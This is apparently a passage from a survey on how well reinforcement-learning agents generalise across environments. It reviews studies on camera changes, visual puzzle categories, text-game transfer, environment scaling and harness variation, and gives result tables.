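Large camera changes are the harder problem for agents trained with stronger alterations. VIGOR handled small shifts in camera position well, but neither it nor any of the earlier methods kept reliable control when Park and colleagues rotated the camera by up to 27 degrees in an easier test and up to 72 degrees in a harder one. Blending in a photograph does not imitate how rotating the camera changes the robot's outline. In some images the robot was completely out of frame, so the task was no longer a block MDP. Engineers can add new viewpoints to the training data with a simulator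 or with a model that generates them, as in the robot-arm experiment with swapped cameras.

VIGOR's tests follow the protocol of *RL-ViGen* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a wider benchmark that covers driving, indoor navigation, walking robots, robot arms and a robotic hand. None of the eight methods tested in *RL-ViGen* was best throughout. For the robotic hand, every method except SGQN failed after large changes in the camera's position, direction and field of view. SGQN trains the agent to concentrate on the pixels that most affect its decisions.

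Changes in layout were difficult for every method. Agents that had learned to drive on highways did poorly on narrow roads, in tunnels and at roundabouts. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the weather changed too, so layout may not be the only cause. All methods also did poorly when Yuan and colleagues replaced the robot arm with a different model. They point out that such changes affect the available actions and their results as well as the images. Training on recoloured images of a highway gives an agent no practice at steering round a roundabout.

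## Vision-language and language agents trained across many environments

Developers of general-purpose agents often train one large pretrained model on entirely different tasks, such as a tile game, an online shop and a simulated kitchen, hoping that it will do better in environments outside this training. This is still the domain generalisation argument, with each environment as a domain, but premise 1 is much weaker because the task itself changes, which it doesn't when a room is only recoloured.

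An online shop and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, have different rules, actions and rewards. They do not form a block MDP, so there is no common hidden state for an encoder to recover. They could still share a skill, such as planning several steps ahead. Premise 1 then becomes the claim that some skill or strategy helps in every environment, including the new one. This is much harder to check than whether wall colour is irrelevant. The agent also has to recognise which environment it is in, because the rules depend on the environment. Training a model to hide the environment's identity, as MISA and DARL do with backgrounds, would remove information the agent needs.

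The position paper *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes adding tasks under fixed rules from adding environments with new rules. It argues that more experience in a fixed world can't replace experience in different worlds.

### Six categories of visual puzzle

In *Gym-V*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) tested how well skills transfer between visual tasks. Their 179 environments present images and check the agent's answers automatically. The transfer test used six categories of single-turn environments, in which the agent receives one image and gives a complete answer. The categories include Geometry (such as finding the smallest circle around a set of points), Logic (such as small Sudokus) and Cognition (such as mental rotation).

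For each category, they trained a copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a pretrained model that takes images and text, on all but two of the category's environments. They then tested each copy on the two omitted environments from every category, so even the results within a category come from environments the copy wasn't trained on. The table gives the change in score, in points out of 100.

| Trained on | Algorithmic | Cognition | Geometry | Graphs | Logic | Puzzles |
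|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before training | 3.6 | 31.6 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 36.7 | 7.5 |
| Algorithmic | +0.9 | +15.5 | +2.1 | +0.5 | +9.2 | +0.5 |
| Cognition | +2.2 | +16.7 | +3.2 | +0.5 | +5.8 | +4.7 |
| Geometry | −1.1 | +4.6 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.9 | −3.4 |
| Graphs | +0.1 | +8.7 | +2.8 | +0.1 | +8.4 | +3.5 |
| Logic | +2.3 | +11.0 | +1.9 | −0.1 | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| Puzzles | +1.9 | +8.5 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +9.9 | +6.9 |

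Scores rose in 25 of the 30 cases where the training and test categories differed, and the average gain across all 30 was 3.8 points. Most of this gain was in Cognition and Logic, which improved whichever category the model had trained on. In the other four categories, the average gain was only 1.3 points. Training on Puzzles improved Logic scores more than training on Logic did. The model may have learned something general, such as how to set out an answer, rather than a skill specific to one category.

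Meng and colleagues conclude that training on broad categories transfers well and training on narrow ones can hurt. They measure a category's breadth of transfer by adding up its gains and ignoring its losses:

$$B(s)=\sum_t \max(0,\Delta_{s\to t}),$$

where $\Delta_{s\to t}$ is the change in category $t$ after training on category $s$. Cognition has the highest total (33.1) and Geometry the lowest (17.1). However, the sum includes the gain in the training category itself. Without it, Cognition falls from first to fifth, with 16.4, and Algorithmic leads with 27.8. This version is a little unfair to Cognition, which loses one of the two targets that improved after any training. Geometry comes last either way, with 10.5.

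The explanation for Geometry's poor result is less certain. Meng and colleagues suggest that many geometry tasks reduce to estimating a single quantity, whereas Cognition and Puzzles involve more varied skills, but they did not measure this variety separately. Geometry also had the fewest training environments, six compared with 21 each for Graphs and Puzzles. This can't be the whole explanation, since Cognition had only eight, but using equal numbers of environments would have separated the two factors better.

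### When a learned strategy is wrong elsewhere

Training in one environment can make an agent worse in another, which researchers call negative transfer. After training on Geometry, the model's score fell from 7.5 to 4.1 on Puzzles, the largest loss in the table, and from 3.6 to 2.5 on Algorithmic tasks. Meng and colleagues think that geometry training taught the model to answer immediately with a value read from the picture, while algorithmic tasks require it to simulate a process step by step. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. With two test environments per category, a drop of about one point could also be chance.

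They also trained the model on one multi-turn game at a time and tested it on four. FrozenLake involves crossing a grid without falling into holes, and 2048 involves sliding numbered tiles together. The table gives average returns multiplied by 100.

| Trained on | FrozenLake | 2048 | Minesweeper | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| FrozenLake | 97.7 | −2.5 | 7.6 | 14.1 |
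| 2048 | 26.0 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 12.5 |
| Minesweeper | 45.3 | 1.2 | 42.4 | 15.1 |
| Sokoban | 35.7 | 1.1 | 6.2 | 31.8 |

Training on FrozenLake made the model worse at 2048. Meng and colleagues suggest that it had learned cautious, local moves in FrozenLake, where the command "left" moves one character, and that these don't suit 2048, where "left" moves every tile.

Meng and colleagues also say that interaction over many turns amplifies problems with transfer. The table gives limited support for this. Only one of the 12 results between different games is negative, compared with five of the 30 between single-turn categories, and training on each of the other three games considerably improved performance on FrozenLake. The two experiments are also hard to compare, because one trained on whole categories and the other on single games.

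### Rules and captions

An agent that moves between games needs domain-specific information about the current game's rules, much as the robots had to estimate friction before pushing an object. When Meng and colleagues removed the rules from the prompt, the model largely failed to learn Sokoban and did worse at FrozenLake and 2048. Minesweeper was an exception, perhaps because the numbers revealed during play give enough guidance. A record of the last few turns partly made up for the missing rules, since the model could see what its earlier actions had done.

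Image captions also improved learning in all four environments where Meng and colleagues tested them. When the task was to find the longest path through a graph, the model made little progress from the image alone but came close to the best possible score with a caption. Meng and colleagues froze the model's vision encoder, so reinforcement learning could change how the model used visual features but not how the encoder extracted them. This is almost the reverse of MISA and DARL, which mainly aim to learn an invariant encoder.

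### Language agents trained in one environment

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) asked which training environments best preserve an agent's performance in other environments. They used the text environments WebShop (finding a product in an online shop), Sokoban, ALFWorld (household tasks) and SciWorld (laboratory experiments). They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a pretrained language model, in one environment at a time and tested it in the other three, running each experiment with three random seeds.

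The model almost never succeeded in SciWorld at first, so the researchers also trained a version on expert SciWorld demonstrations mixed with the model's own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. The table gives this version's success rates.

| Trained in | ALFWorld (%) | WebShop (%) | Sokoban (%) | SciWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
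| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Training in each environment improved the model's performance there and lowered it in all the others. Training in SciWorld lowered performance elsewhere the least, and training in ALFWorld lowered it the most.

More information in each state and harder planning in the training environment were both associated with better performance in other environments. Liu and colleagues measured information by the average length of a state's description, and planning difficulty by the average number of steps an agent took, counting failed attempts as 50 steps. Sokoban and SciWorld had long descriptions and needed many steps. WebShop's descriptions were also long, but its tasks took fewer steps. ALFWorld's descriptions were only about half as long as the others'.

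Realism and similarity explained the results less well. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve manipulating objects in rooms, yet training in ALFWorld reduced performance in SciWorld more than training in Sokoban did. But with only four environments, many other properties could fit the same ranking. Liu and colleagues call this evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

An alternative explanation is that the model loses more general ability the more it learns about one environment. One test of this doubled the training in Sokoban, which brought the total gain in success rate there to about 68 points, compared with 61 in ALFWorld. The longer-trained Sokoban model still did better in WebShop than the model trained in ALFWorld (36.9% vs. 30.5%), but no better in SciWorld (9.7% vs. 10.0%). The amount learned is therefore not the only factor, but it may matter.

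### Irrelevant text and explicit reasoning

Liu and colleagues then added irrelevant text to the state descriptions in about half of the training episodes. In a household task, for example, they might add that a wall is blue. The goals, actions and rewards stayed the same, so this is a text version of image augmentation.

The added text improved results in other environments in 11 of 15 comparisons across both versions of the model, with an average gain of 2.8 points over all 15. The largest gain was in WebShop after training in Sokoban, from 15.0% to 24.8%. But the model did better than before reinforcement learning in only one of the 15 comparisons, so the added text mostly reduced the performance lost through that training.

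Liu and colleagues conclude that richer states cause better generalisation. However, the added text also varied, so the model may have improved by learning to ignore changing details rather than because the descriptions were longer. One of their suggested additions to ALFWorld is a monitor that displays a page from WebShop, so WebShop would not be completely new to a model trained with that text.

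Step-by-step reasoning before each action made a larger difference in some cases. After training in ALFWorld, the model completed 30.5% of WebShop tasks with reasoning and 1.0% without it. Reasoning did not always help, and the model trained without it sometimes did better in the training environment. Liu and colleagues think that without reasoning, the model learns shallow patterns that work only in that environment.

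Their design can't test the central claim about training on several environments. If a model is trained only in Sokoban, nothing in its training data can separate a general planning skill from a habit that works only there.

### What pretraining contributes

A pretrained model may already have skills that are useful in a new environment. The version of Llama without demonstrations completed 25.8% of ALFWorld tasks before any training there. A good result in a new environment may therefore mean that reinforcement learning preserved an existing ability, not that the model learned an invariant feature.

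Broad preliminary training can also protect a skill during later training in another environment, but only if it includes something like that skill. Training in Sokoban reduced the WebShop success rate from 34.4% to 15.0% for the model without preliminary training on demonstrations, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% for the model with it. The effect reversed for Sokoban, which was not in the preliminary data. After training in ALFWorld, the Sokoban success rate rose from 12.5% to 14.0% without the preliminary training and fell from 14.1% to 9.8% with it.

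In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 in five text environments, including WebShop and ALFWorld. Training in one environment raised scores in the others by an average of about 3 points, compared with more than 40 in the training environment. For their larger model, ALFWorld training raised the WebShop score from 28.6 to 34.3, whereas it lowered the WebShop score in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The two studies used different pretrained models, which may explain the difference, although their training set-ups also differed.

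Xi and colleagues found both a clear gain and a clear loss. The gain came after the larger model trained in SearchQA, where an agent answers questions using a search engine. Its WebShop score rose from 28.6 to 47.1 because it had learned to search for key details instead of pasting the whole request into the search box, which both environments reward.

The same model's WebShop score fell to 10.3 after training in BabyAI, a grid world. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the agent had come to depend on this list, which WebShop doesn't provide. As with the coin in CoinRun, a helpful feature never varied in training, so premise 2 failed. But the smaller model's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after the same training, so the list alone can't explain the fall.

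Training in a second environment did not reliably repair the damage. When Xi and colleagues trained the larger model in a crafting game and then in BabyAI, it scored 23.0 on WebShop, compared with 38.3 after the crafting game alone. They also trained on all five environments together and got good overall results, but this left no unseen environment for testing generalisation.

### Varying the number of environments

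In a more direct test, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) in *RLVE* trained four language models on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, using the same training procedure for every set. Each set contained all the smaller ones, and the models were tested on 50 other environments. The environments generate single-turn reasoning problems, such as sorting numbers or solving Sudokus.

Training on more environments consistently improved results on the 50 held-out environments for all four models. A shortage of examples can't explain this, since even one environment can generate unlimited problems. However, the variety of environments increased along with their number, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two. The held-out environments were also a random sample from the same collection of 400 as the training environments, a limitation that CoinRun's original tests shared. The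 tasks involve reasoning without interaction, so the results are only indirect evidence about agents.

Studies of agents that use software tools have found a similar trend. In *Agent World Model* (2026), reinforcement learning on 10 environments made the agent much worse, but training on 100 improved it and training on 526 improved it further. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score in four test areas rose from 18.4% without training environments to 38.5% with almost 2,000, though the gains slowed after 500.

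The training environments did not have to resemble the tests closely. *ToolSpace* (2026) compared the half of its environments most relevant to the tests with a random half, and concluded that the gains did not depend on using the most relevant ones. *EnvScaler* (2026) also found that similarity was not the main factor. These results support the idea that agents can learn a tool-use skill shared across environments, but both comparisons used models trained to copy examples rather than with reinforcement learning.

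With a fixed amount of data, training on more environments is not always better. Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, trained 849 models to copy an expert's solutions to tasks in simulated apps. They varied the number of apps, the number of tasks in each app and the data stored in them. Training on 8 apps worked best with 64 to 512 tasks in total, but 64 apps worked best with 4,096 or more. A model may need enough practice in each app before it benefits from more apps.

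They then compared two training sets of 32,768 tasks. One had 32 apps, and the other had 64, with fewer instructions per app but four different databases for each instruction and more irrelevant data. On a difficult set of phone-assistant tasks, the more varied set raised success from 38.4% to 45.0% for the smallest of three models, but only from 73.8% to 74.1% for the largest. The largest model may already have learned in pretraining much of what the extra variety taught the smallest.

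### The same tasks through different interfaces

Premise 1 is much stronger if the tasks stay the same and only the agent's interface changes. Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. A harness is the software between a model and its task. It controls the model's instructions, tools, observations, memory and working procedure. Bai and colleagues made three versions of each of these five components, giving $3^5=243$ possible harnesses.

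They chose 18 of these so that every pair of versions from different components appears together exactly twice. This means, for example, that the format of the observations can't be predicted from the tool names. They also assigned harnesses to tasks at random, so the harness should carry no information about the task, as premise 3 requires. The table gives a small model's success rates on general computer tasks with harnesses it was not trained on.

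| Harnesses in training | New combinations (%) | Claude Code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 37.3 | 39.0 |
| Three, covering every version | 48.8 | 43.8 |
| 18 chosen at random | 47.9 | 42.8 |
| 18 balanced | 52.8 | 45.4 |

Claude Code is a separate commercial harness, so it is a harder test than new combinations of familiar components. The balanced set did best in both tests, where how the training harnesses varied mattered more than how many there were. On these tasks, three harnesses that covered every version did slightly better than 18 random ones. With the same amount of training, the balanced set also beat the full set of 243 harnesses, even though the full set included the combinations used in the test.

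For a larger model, training on the balanced set raised success with new combinations from 48.1% to 58.6%, while success with the original harness barely changed, from 59.8% to 59.6%. Training on the balanced set is much closer to the ideal case of the coloured walls than training on unrelated games is.

### Whether the training separates the features

None of these agent studies adds a term to the training objective to separate invariant from domain-specific features. Bai and colleagues use the ordinary reinforcement learning objective and rely on balanced data, while the other studies rely on pretraining, more environments or added variation. The successes across these studies show that useful behaviour can transfer, but not that the model has isolated an invariant representation and discarded domain-specific information.

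Some recent work on language models uses the invariance argument explicitly. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) applies invariant risk minimisation to learning facts from text. Repeating "The capital of France is Berlin" in the training data makes a model more likely to output it, but a claim deserves more trust if it holds across independent sources such as newspapers, encyclopedias and teachers. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) uses the same theory to interpret why training on varied examples of incorrect reasoning can help, treating each type of error as a domain.

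*Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (2026) builds invariance into the training of language models that learn to reason from another model's solutions. Ordinary reasoning datasets aren't grouped by logical structure, so the method constructs groups of problems that share the same structure. Doing the same for agents would require groups of environments that share a known strategy. Designers can build such groups by changing the interface to one task, but to group Sokoban with an online shop, they would first have to work out what strategy the two share.
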